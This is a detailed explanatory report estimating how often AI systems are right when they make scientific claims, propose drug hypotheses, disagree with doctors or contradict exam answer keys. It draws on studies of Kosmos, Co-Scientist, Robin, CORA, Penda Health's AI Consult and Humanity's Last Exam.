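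By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, according to Epoch AI. This isn't a success rate for any model, because the 17 include solutions from outside Epoch AI and may include some from its own extra attempts with larger budgets. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 manuscripts contained solutions to many of the problems, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems its model attempted or what the attempts cost. Still, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed, so a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt is a poor guide to what a larger effort can achieve.

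The count of 68 also slightly overstates the number of separate problems. Three of the statements concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Each of the three proposes a different answer, so a proof of the right one would settle all three.

Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted 353 formal statements and resolved nine, or 2.5% (95% interval 1–5%). Only some of the nine results settled the problem that the statement was meant to express. Epoch AI tries to prevent such mismatches before a model starts work. It took 50 of its 68 statements from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library, wrote the other 18 with the help of software, and had Bloom compare each of those 18 with the original problem.

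## How often do AI hypotheses in the natural sciences survive testing?

Testing a hypothesis about living cells requires someone to analyse data or run an experiment, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. Experiments are so slow and expensive that most studies test only a handful of a model's hypotheses. A quicker and cheaper option is to have scientists check the statements in a model's written reports, as the developers of a system called Kosmos did.

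### The 102 statements from Kosmos

In November 2025, the San Francisco company Edison Scientific introduced Kosmos, an AI system that takes a dataset and a broad question from a scientist. For up to 12 hours, agents based on language models search the literature and write code to analyse the data, and Kosmos uses their pooled results to choose the next tasks. It then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

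In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to grade 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. Graders marked a statement supported if they reproduced it with their own analysis or found support for it in the literature, and refuted if they got a different result. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages and add up to 102.

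| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The interpretation statements combine several results into a conclusion, so they come closest to what a scientist would call a discovery. Eight of the 19 failed, a claim error rate of 42%. Even the wide interval in the table is probably too narrow, because statements from one report share the same data and often the same reasoning.

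The 42% figure is not a reliable error rate for new conclusions, because some of the 19 interpretations may have been familiar. A grader cannot find support in the literature for a truly new conclusion, so the grader had to check any such conclusions with another analysis rather than a new experiment. The rate could also be too high, since a grader who chose a different statistical method might refute a sound statement.

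One of the discoveries Edison highlights shows why interpretation is harder than analysis. Kosmos used genetic data to look for proteins that influence scarring of the heart muscle. It found 32, as did human analysts working separately, and 31 were the same. Both analyses pointed to a protein called SOD2. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a binding site for a particular microRNA, a small molecule that regulates genes. Current databases predict no such site at that position, so the proposed mechanism had little support.

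Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weak interpretations to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Their graders also noticed that it often made claims that were too strong. A typical account of one discovery contains 25 claims, so if 79.4% of them are accurate, about five are wrong.

Edison ran the evaluation itself and chose the three reports, which it describes as representative. Its procedure may also have helped Kosmos slightly. Graders could at first answer "unsure", and the team reviewed those answers. If the team judged a statement badly formed or incomplete, it gave the grader a clarification or more information, which a reader of the original report would not have had, and then asked for a definite verdict.

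The paper presents seven discoveries in detail, four of them as new contributions. In the most ambitious, Kosmos proposed that certain neurons in ageing mice lose enzymes called flippases, and that this loss exposes a signal that prompts immune cells to eat the neurons. The researchers found the same pattern of gene activity in another group's mouse data, though the changes were smaller. That is better evidence than agreement between two analyses of one dataset, but it does not show immune cells eating the neurons. Nor can an error rate be calculated from seven showcased successes without a count of the failures.

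### An outside test with random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about the effects of radiation. They checked whether the genes Kosmos had picked predicted the outcome any better than genes picked at random.

The first hypothesis was that a cell line's response to radiation depends on how active its DNA-repair genes were beforehand. The data covered four cell lines, and those with more active repair genes responded slightly less. About 76% of 10,000 random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as false. "Unsupported" would be safer, because with only four lines even a perfect rank correlation would not have reached the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. Four lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in one direction or the other would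 arise by chance one time in 12.

The second hypothesis named two genes whose activity was supposed to predict how 16 breast cancer cell lines respond. One, OGT, did no better than a typical random gene. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. The third hypothesis was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. In 248 patients, it ranked risk better than about 98% of random sets, but only modestly better than guessing. When the sets were compared by the size of the difference in risk, 37% of random sets did at least as well.

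Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one. However, they tested the hypotheses on the same datasets Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos selected CDO1 because it stood out in those data, it would stand out again when they tested it. Finding out whether the relationship is real would require testing it in new cell lines.

### Laboratory tests

Laboratory experiments provide the new data that these evaluations lack. Most tests with known counts involve existing drugs, which researchers can buy and try on cells within weeks.

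Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, for pairs of drugs that would harm breast cancer cells but spare non-cancerous breast cells. They tested every pair it proposed, then gave it the results and tested four more pairs.

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked it which proteins to target to prevent liver scarring, and tested the answers on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from stem cells.

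Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest new experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye engulf debris.

| Test | Proposed | Selected by people | Tested | Confirmed | Control |
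| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, breast cancer, round 1 | 12 pairs | All | 12 | 5 (3 above both positive controls) | Better drug of each pair alone; two standard treatments; two pairs expected to do nothing |
| GPT-4, breast cancer, round 2 | 4 new pairs | All | 4 | 3 | Better drug of each pair alone |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 30 drugs | 5 | 5 | 3 | Non-leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 3 | 1 | Non-leukaemia cells |
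| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 targets | All | 3 | 2 | Organoids without the drug; two targets chosen by a scientist |
| Robin, round 1 | 30 drugs | Top 5 in Robin's ranking | 5 | At least 1 | Solvent without a drug |
| Robin, round 2 | A new list | 10 | 10 | At least 1 | Solvent without a drug |

In the five tests with complete counts, 14 of the 27 hypotheses passed, so about half failed their first experiment. This is only a rough summary, because the criteria for passing differed between tests. All these systems used models from 2025 or earlier.

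### What counted as a success

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues gave a drug pair a positive score if it harmed the cancer cells more than the better of its two drugs did alone. Five of the first 12 pairs scored above zero, but the highest score was only 4.83, and the researchers describe the positive pairs as additive. GPT-4 also chose the standard treatments used as positive controls, which were a low standard for comparison, with scores of 1.02 and −2.59. The researchers concede that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves.

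*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, summarises the first round as three successes among 12 drug pairs, or 25%. If any positive score counts as a success, the rate is five in 12, or 42%. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, at 9–53% and 19–68% respectively. The team later retested three of the five pairs with positive scores, and all three stayed positive. They did not retest the highest-scoring pair, the antifungal itraconazole and the blood-pressure drug atenolol.

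GPT-4's explanation for that pair, that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes, was also wrong. The drug damages fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, a substance mammalian cells do not make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no. An experiment can therefore confirm a predicted effect even when the model's reasoning is wrong.

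In the leukaemia tests, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited cancer cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Gottweis and colleagues then asked the AI for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Of the three that experts picked from its answers, only KIRA6 worked, and its effect depended heavily on the cell line. The table shows the concentration needed for half the maximum inhibition, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

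| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
| --- | --- |
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed a higher concentration of KIRA6 than the control cells, about five times higher for HL-60 and ten times for MOLM-13. It would be false to claim that KIRA6 selectively harms those two lines. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in KG-1a cells some interfered with each other.

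Robin's first success was Y-27632, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. A paper in Robin's literature search had reported that the drug helped the same type of cell engulf material, so the effect was not entirely new. Ghareeb and colleagues say the novelty is in proposing such drugs for dry macular degeneration. In the second round, Robin suggested ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

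Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist's analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human scientist also subtracted a background signal, but it was minimal, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap. Both analyses support the hypothesis that ripasudil has an effect, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of four. Ripasudil also appeared to work better than Y-27632, although the researchers had used ripasudil at five times the concentration. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

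### From cells to patients

None of these experiments tested a treatment on patients. A drug that slows cancer cells in a dish may break down before it reaches a tumour, or harm other organs at the dose required. Gottweis and colleagues add that the tissue around a tumour can make the tumour resistant to a drug, and that a drug may help only some patients. They describe their experiments as a check on whether an idea is viable, not as a substitute for animal studies and clinical trials.

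Binimetinib shows how much a drug's results in cells can differ from its results in patients. It inhibited three of the four leukaemia lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, while inhibiting the control cells took far higher concentrations. Yet in an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone had limited success against leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which may be a better hypothesis. The cell experiment cannot show whether it is, because the drug would inhibit these cells equally well whichever patients it was meant for.

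Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver scarring also showed early promise but then failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or ineffective. They blame this largely on poor laboratory models. Their organoids contain more of the relevant cell types than earlier cultures, but the results can still differ from those of animal studies. Drugs that block a protein called EZH2 had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment, but the one that Guan and colleagues tested had no effect in the organoids.

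The error rate therefore depends on the kind of claim. Roughly half the table's hypotheses that a drug would affect certain cells were wrong. These experiments don't show how often claims that a drug will treat a disease are wrong. That rate is likely to be higher, since most drugs that fail in cells will also fail in patients, and some that succeed in cells will fail later.

### How often would other candidates have worked?

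Even an accurate hit rate (the share of tested candidates that work) means little unless we know how often other candidates would have worked. Suppose one in five randomly chosen drug pairs would have passed GPT-4's test. Twelve random pairs would then produce three or more successes about 44% of the time, so GPT-4's result would be unremarkable. If only one random pair in 100 would have passed, a set of 12 would produce three or more successes about once in 5,000 tries.

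Abdel-Rehim and colleagues' results for single drugs suggest that harming cells in a dish is easy, though they did not test random pairs. Of the 18 individual drugs in GPT-4's pairs, 12 were toxic to the cancer cells. Eleven also harmed the non-cancerous cells. When the team left out the highest dose, six drugs reduced survival in the cancer cells and eight did so in the non-cancerous cells, the opposite of what the prompt had asked for.

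*Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, a review of efforts to design small protein-like drugs, recommends comparing a complex model's candidates with random ones, a simple model's and experts' choices. The random candidates show whether any intelligent ranking is useful, the simple model shows whether the complex one adds anything, and the experts' choices represent current practice. Each method should have the same budget and practical constraints, because otherwise a method that gets more help from people will look better. The review also recommends that researchers fix the candidate list and the definition of success before testing, and count a molecule that nobody can make as a failure.

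Guan and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between an AI's hypotheses and an expert's. Co-Scientist suggested three targets, and drugs against two of them, HDAC and BRD4, reduced scarring in organoids without poisoning them. The drug against the third, DNMT1, was toxic and did not reduce scarring. One of the paper's authors chose two other targets after reviewing the literature, and neither worked.

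Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's two did, but this is very weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better. If two of the five targets were certain to work and the five were split at random into a list of three and a list of two, both would be on Co-Scientist's list of three 30% of the time. The scientist may also have been at a disadvantage, because he was choosing targets that Co-Scientist had not already named. The team tried three drugs against BRD4 and only one against each of his targets, but the extra attempts didn't affect the result because all three BRD4 drugs worked.

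The tests in the table are too small for a convincing comparison, since none had more than 12 candidates. Researchers would need to test about 80 candidates from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 20% and 40%. The review of medical research also describes comparisons between AI-generated questions and expert hypotheses as still limited. Outside medicine, *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* lists laboratory tests of model-proposed battery materials, solar cell additives and chemical reaction conditions, but it doesn't give the counts needed to calculate a hit rate.

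Selection by experts complicates the comparison further. When oncologists pick five drugs from a list of 30, the result depends on their judgement as well as on the quality of Co-Scientist's list. A fair test would have the same oncologists also choose five from 30 drugs suggested by another source. The problem is more extreme in *Hakken* (2026), which describes a system that predicts missing links between biological entities such as genes and diseases. From almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses, experts chose three, all with confidence scores above 0.8, for an independent laboratory to test. Even if all three succeeded, that would be very little evidence about the rest.

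Some studies compare models without humans selecting which of their proposals to test. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studies experiments that switch off genes to find the few, called hits, that affect a cell in a particular way. A model chooses some genes to test, sees which were hits and then chooses more. Every language model in the study did worse when the researchers withheld earlier results, so the models were learning from the experiments and not just recalling well-known genes. A program trained specifically to use this feedback still found hits more effectively than the language models.

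## When a model disagrees with a doctor, how often is the model right?

A model can also surprise an expert by contradicting her about a single case. If a doctor thinks a patient has bronchitis and a model suggests pneumonia, she has to decide within minutes whether to change her mind. Even if she knows the model is right in 85% of all cases, she can't tell from that how often it is right when it disagrees with her, because most of its right answers are ones she would have given too.

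### From accuracy to disagreements

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. When the model and the doctor disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the model's accuracy and d the doctor's. If their errors are independent, only the model is right in a(1 − d) of cases and only the doctor is right in d(1 − a), so

share of disagreements in which the model is right = a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + d(1 − a))

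If the model is right in 85% of cases (a = 0.85) and the doctor in 75% (d = 0.75), only the model is right in 21.25% of cases and only the doctor in 11.25%. They disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the model is right in 65% of those. Against a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the same model would be right in only 23% of disagreements.

Errors are rarely independent, because a patient with unusual symptoms can mislead both of them. Cases that both get right or both get wrong add equally to the two accuracies, so the whole difference of 10 percentage points has to come from the disagreements. If the model and the doctor disagree in only 20% of cases, the model must be right in 15% and the doctor in 5%. The model is then right in 75% of disagreements. More generally, if D is the share of cases in which they disagree,

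share of disagreements in which the model is right = 1/2 + (a − d) / 2D

If the model is 85% accurate and the doctor is 75% accurate, they can disagree on anywhere from 10% to 40% of cases. The model is right in every disagreement if the rate is 10%, but in only 62.5% of them if it is 40%, so the two accuracies alone don't determine how often the model is right when they disagree.

Most medical questions have more than two possible answers, so a model and a doctor can disagree and both be wrong. In the example with independent errors, both are wrong in 3.75% of cases. If they never give the same wrong answer, the model is right in 59% of disagreements, the doctor in 31% and neither in 10%.

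The formula also helps with studies that report only overall accuracy. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison by Brodeur and colleagues on real emergency-department cases from a Boston hospital. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 performed about as well as internal medicine physicians at every stage from triage to admission. If a model and a doctor are equally accurate, each is right equally often when they disagree. The model would therefore have been right in at most about half of its disagreements with those physicians, and in fewer if both were wrong in some of them.

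### Disagreements in a virtual clinic

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, counted disagreements between an AI and doctors in real care. They studied 461 visits in June and July 2024 to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, with the technology company K Health. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. The AI then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor sees the patient by video. The AI combines several machine-learning models trained on medical records with rules based on clinical guidelines, and it is not a language model.

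The AI's first recommendations matched the doctor's final decisions in 262 visits (57%). A difference over one laboratory test was enough to count a visit among the 199 disagreements. Experienced doctors then rated both sides' recommendations as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful.

In 88 of the 199 disagreements, the two sides received the same rating or differed only between optimal and reasonable. In the other 111, one side was rated higher and the other's recommendation was rated inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these, or 64% (95% interval 55–72%), and the doctor in 40. Across all 199 disagreements, the AI was clearly better in 36% and the doctor in 20%. The better recommendation was not necessarily right, because an inadequate one counted as better than a potentially harmful one.

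The result depended on the complaint. Among visits in which the AI and the doctor received different ratings, the AI was rated higher in about 82% of those for urinary symptoms, 58% of those for respiratory symptoms and half of those for vaginal symptoms. A common criticism of the doctors was that they had not ordered tests, such as a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Doctors were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department.

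Doctors also sometimes had information that the AI lacked. Some patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, and some conditions, such as oral thrush, were visible on camera. In these cases the AI may have made a sensible recommendation given the information it had, but the doctor's recommendation was better for the patient.

It is unclear how many of these doctors knowingly rejected the AI's advice. They could read it before deciding only by scrolling down the page, and nobody recorded whether they did. If good advice often changed doctors' minds, those cases no longer count as disagreements, so the remaining ones contain an unusually large share of the AI's mistakes. The AI would then have done better against doctors who had not seen its advice. But doctors may also have followed some bad advice, which would have the opposite effect.

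The AI also withheld its recommendations when its confidence about a case's urgency was low. It did so in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records (21%), and Zeltzer and colleagues excluded these visits. The 64% therefore applies only to cases in which the system was fairly confident, and only to common complaints for which earlier work had found it accurate.

The ratings are open to bias. K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the adjudication, though researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation of its results. The adjudicators could tell which recommendations came from the AI because the format was different. They read transcripts instead of watching the videos, and did not know how the patients fared afterwards.

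### Answers with citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the uncertainty over what doctors had seen. In the study, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. The system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook and passes what it finds to Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight language model.

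The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. Neither figure shows who was right when they disagreed, but the paper's other counts make it possible to work this out for all 736 decisions:

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right | 473 | 171 |
| CORA wrong | 48 | 44 |

Only one side was right in 219 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those, or 78%. Both were wrong in another 44 decisions, where they may have chosen the same wrong answer or different ones. If they always chose different ones, CORA was right in 171 of 263 disagreements, or 65%. The true share is between 65% and 78%.

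CORA and the physicians were wrong on the same decisions more often than expected by chance. Both were wrong in 44 decisions. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and if its errors had been independent of the physicians', both would have been wrong in about 27.

The physicians would have scored 87.5% by accepting every answer from CORA, about five points more than they scored using their own judgement. It would be rash to assume the same would happen in a clinic. The questions came from public collections of exam questions, which may have been in CORA's training data. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, less than half of the original set. CORA was right on 62% of open-ended questions based on case reports published since the start of 2025. No physicians answered those questions, so it is unknown how often CORA would have been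 right when it disagreed with them.

Before making a final choice, each physician judged whether any of the cited passages supported CORA's answer. The next table covers the 219 decisions in which exactly one side was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA was right | Physician adopted CORA's right answer | Physician kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
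| At least one supports the answer | 121 of 144 (84%) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 50 of 75 (67%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had some reason to trust an answer with a supporting citation, since the odds that CORA was right were about five to one with such a citation and two to one without. But when CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Physicians also failed to adopt CORA's answer in 33 of 50 cases where it was right but no citation seemed to support it.

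This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. There were also only 23 cases, and the 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Randomly attaching good and bad citations to right and wrong answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

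### False alarms in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work during patient visits. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. The tool, AI Consult, shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice.

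*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 primary care visits. Clinicians with access to a decision-support tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

A red alert means the model disagrees with the clinician, so the study also gives a rough idea of how often the model is wrong. Independent physicians who didn't know about the tool read the notes from a sample of visits and recorded whether each contained a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how often they found one, by the colour of the last alert.

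| Subject of the alert | Red | Yellow | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

By this measure, 54% of the final red alerts about a diagnosis and 32% of those about treatment were false alarms. Alerts about tests were uninformative, since physicians found errors about as often after a green tick as after a red alert. For the other three subjects, errors were more common after a red alert.

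These false-alarm rates are approximate. The physicians judged the visit rather than the alert, so an alert could be wrong even when they found a mistake, because the clinician had made a different one. An alert could also identify a real problem that the physicians considered too small to count. The table leaves out many alerts that clinicians followed, because fixing the problem usually turned the last alert yellow or green. It does include clinicians who never saw the alerts because the software ran silently.

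Clinicians' feedback suggests fewer bad alerts, but it is weaker evidence. They rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses and gave a thumbs down to 5.5% of those. The ratings cover green ticks as well as red pop-ups, so they don't measure how often a warning was unhelpful. In comments, some clinicians complained of too many alerts and of advice that kept changing. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. During development, Penda relaxed the threshold for red alerts about missing details in a patient's history because the tool raised too many.

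*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients. The tool still used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, neutral in 4% and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought 72% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

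The trial's 4% and the earlier 54% measure different things. The trial's panel judged whether the advice was acceptable, and advice to check a child's breathing again can be acceptable even if the clinician has made no mistake. The 54% is the share of alerts after which other physicians found no error in the diagnosis. A clinician who wants to know whether an alert means she is wrong needs a measure closer to the second.

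Patients' outcomes did not establish whether the tool's advice was right. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but it was compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Good advice could have produced this result, because most patients in primary care recover anyway and clinicians often followed the advice only in part.

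An earlier version of the tool gave longer advice when a clinician asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of its responses from 2024. The physicians rated 86% as helpful and found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115, or 7.8%. Clinicians adopted 67 of those 115 at least in part, but follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. For example, the model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although readings are normally lower in Nairobi because the city is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

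### Who decides which side was right?

All these figures depend on what the researchers treat as the right answer. Most of the studies use the opinion of other doctors, who often disagree among themselves. Buckley and colleagues collected doctors' scores for written answers to six kinds of medical task, and report how often the doctors agreed on five. Two doctors who graded the same answer agreed 67% of the time on the task with the most detailed marking scheme, 88% on the emergency-department cases, and 95% on a set of treatment decisions.

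High agreement can be misleading if nearly all answers deserve the same mark, because two careless graders who always give full marks will agree every time. Many studies therefore report kappa, which is 0 if graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the 2025 Penda study, kappa was 0.23 for whether a visit contained a diagnosis error and 0.22 for whether it contained a treatment error. The physicians rating the visits had received training and example ratings, but still agreed only slightly more often than chance. Three quarters of the rated visits had a single rater, so many of the errors in the table of alerts are one physician's opinion.

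If graders sometimes pick the wrong side at random, they pull the measured rate towards 50%, which can make a good model look worse than it is and a bad one look better. Suppose the model is right in 75% of disagreements and the graders choose the wrong side in 20% of them. They will credit the model with 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 65%. Graders who prefer familiar practices, or who know which answer came from the AI, can shift the result in either direction.

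Graders may also be least reliable when the AI and the doctor disagree. Zeltzer and colleagues called in a third adjudicator when the first two gave clearly different ratings. This happened in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor disagreed, but in only 2 of the 85 sampled visits where they agreed. The adjudicators' final scores agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.76, but by then they had discussed the difficult cases together.

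A panel can establish whether experienced doctors, given the same record, would accept a recommendation, but not what was wrong with the patient if the record is incomplete or the whole profession shares a mistake. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, so they could notice things the notes omitted, and they assessed the plans without knowing which were assisted. The team also ran laboratory tests for common conditions, which can detect an infection that everyone has missed.

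Later events can settle other disagreements. Michigan Public describes a Kenyan clinician who would have sent a child home if not for an alert from AI Consult. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. But if she had ignored the alert, the child might never have come back, and nobody at the clinic would have learned that the model was right. Treatment also makes it harder to tell who was right. A patient who recovers after taking antibiotics may have had a bacterial infection, or a virus that would have cleared up without them.

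The dermatology study could give exact error counts for both sides because an exam key has a definite answer to every question. But some keys are disputed, and even an exam with a perfect key tests knowledge on written cases, in which someone has already chosen the facts to include. The result also depends on the marking rule. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most about the first 40 words of difficult published cases. It included the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42% of them, but put it first in only 12%. In the 30% where the right diagnosis was listed but not first, a doctor who disagreed with the model's first choice could count the model as right or wrong, depending on how far down the list she read.

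Sometimes neither the model nor the doctor can be judged right, because both options are reasonable. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 such dilemmas, including one about whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. They asked 25 physicians to choose between two defensible recommendations in each. The physicians often disagreed (kappa 0.24), and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. But 11 of the 12 models each gave the same recommendation all ten times it was asked in at least half of the cases, and the models were no less consistent when the physicians were divided. A model can therefore contradict a doctor every time she asks, even when many of her colleagues would agree with her.

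## When a model says a published answer or paper is wrong, how often is it right?

A model can also contradict work that has been through some kind of review, such as an exam's answer key, a published paper or a widely used program. Because review catches some mistakes, the model may be right less often in these cases than when it contradicts one busy doctor. But the quality of review varies a lot, and audits have found many wrong answers in some of the best-known tests for language models.

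The model's own accuracy matters just as much. The formula for disagreements with a doctor also works for an answer key. Suppose 90% of the key's answers are right, the model's errors are independent of the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. When the model contradicts the key, it will be right only 8% of the time if it answers 45% of the questions correctly, but 66% of the time if it answers 95% correctly. A rate measured on one model can therefore be out of date for a better one.

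### An exam made of questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models failed. Every model had to fail each short-answer question, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right because it might have guessed. Human reviewers then read the questions, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

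This procedure lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and about 13,000 questions passed the test against the models. If only 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%.

FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's organisers then had several experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and let the question writers reply. They put the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert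 makes a question disputed, and they estimate 15.4% for the whole public set. They argue that some answers come from the question writers' own experiments, which a reviewer can't look up, and that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper the others had missed.

If the 18% are all among the 25%, about seven in ten questions that at least one expert disputed remained in dispute after further review, which gives a rough idea of how well a human expert's objection holds up. The organisers were judging their own exam, so a neutral panel might have upheld more of the objections.

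These figures do not show how often a model is right when it contradicts the key, because a model can also be wrong on a question whose key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. A team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had experts check all 2,500 questions. The experts found 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many repairs changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, which doesn't affect scores. On the text-only questions whose wording or official answer did change, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the changes and between 43% and 52% after them. Even where the original question was faulty, the models gave the corrected answer only about half the time.

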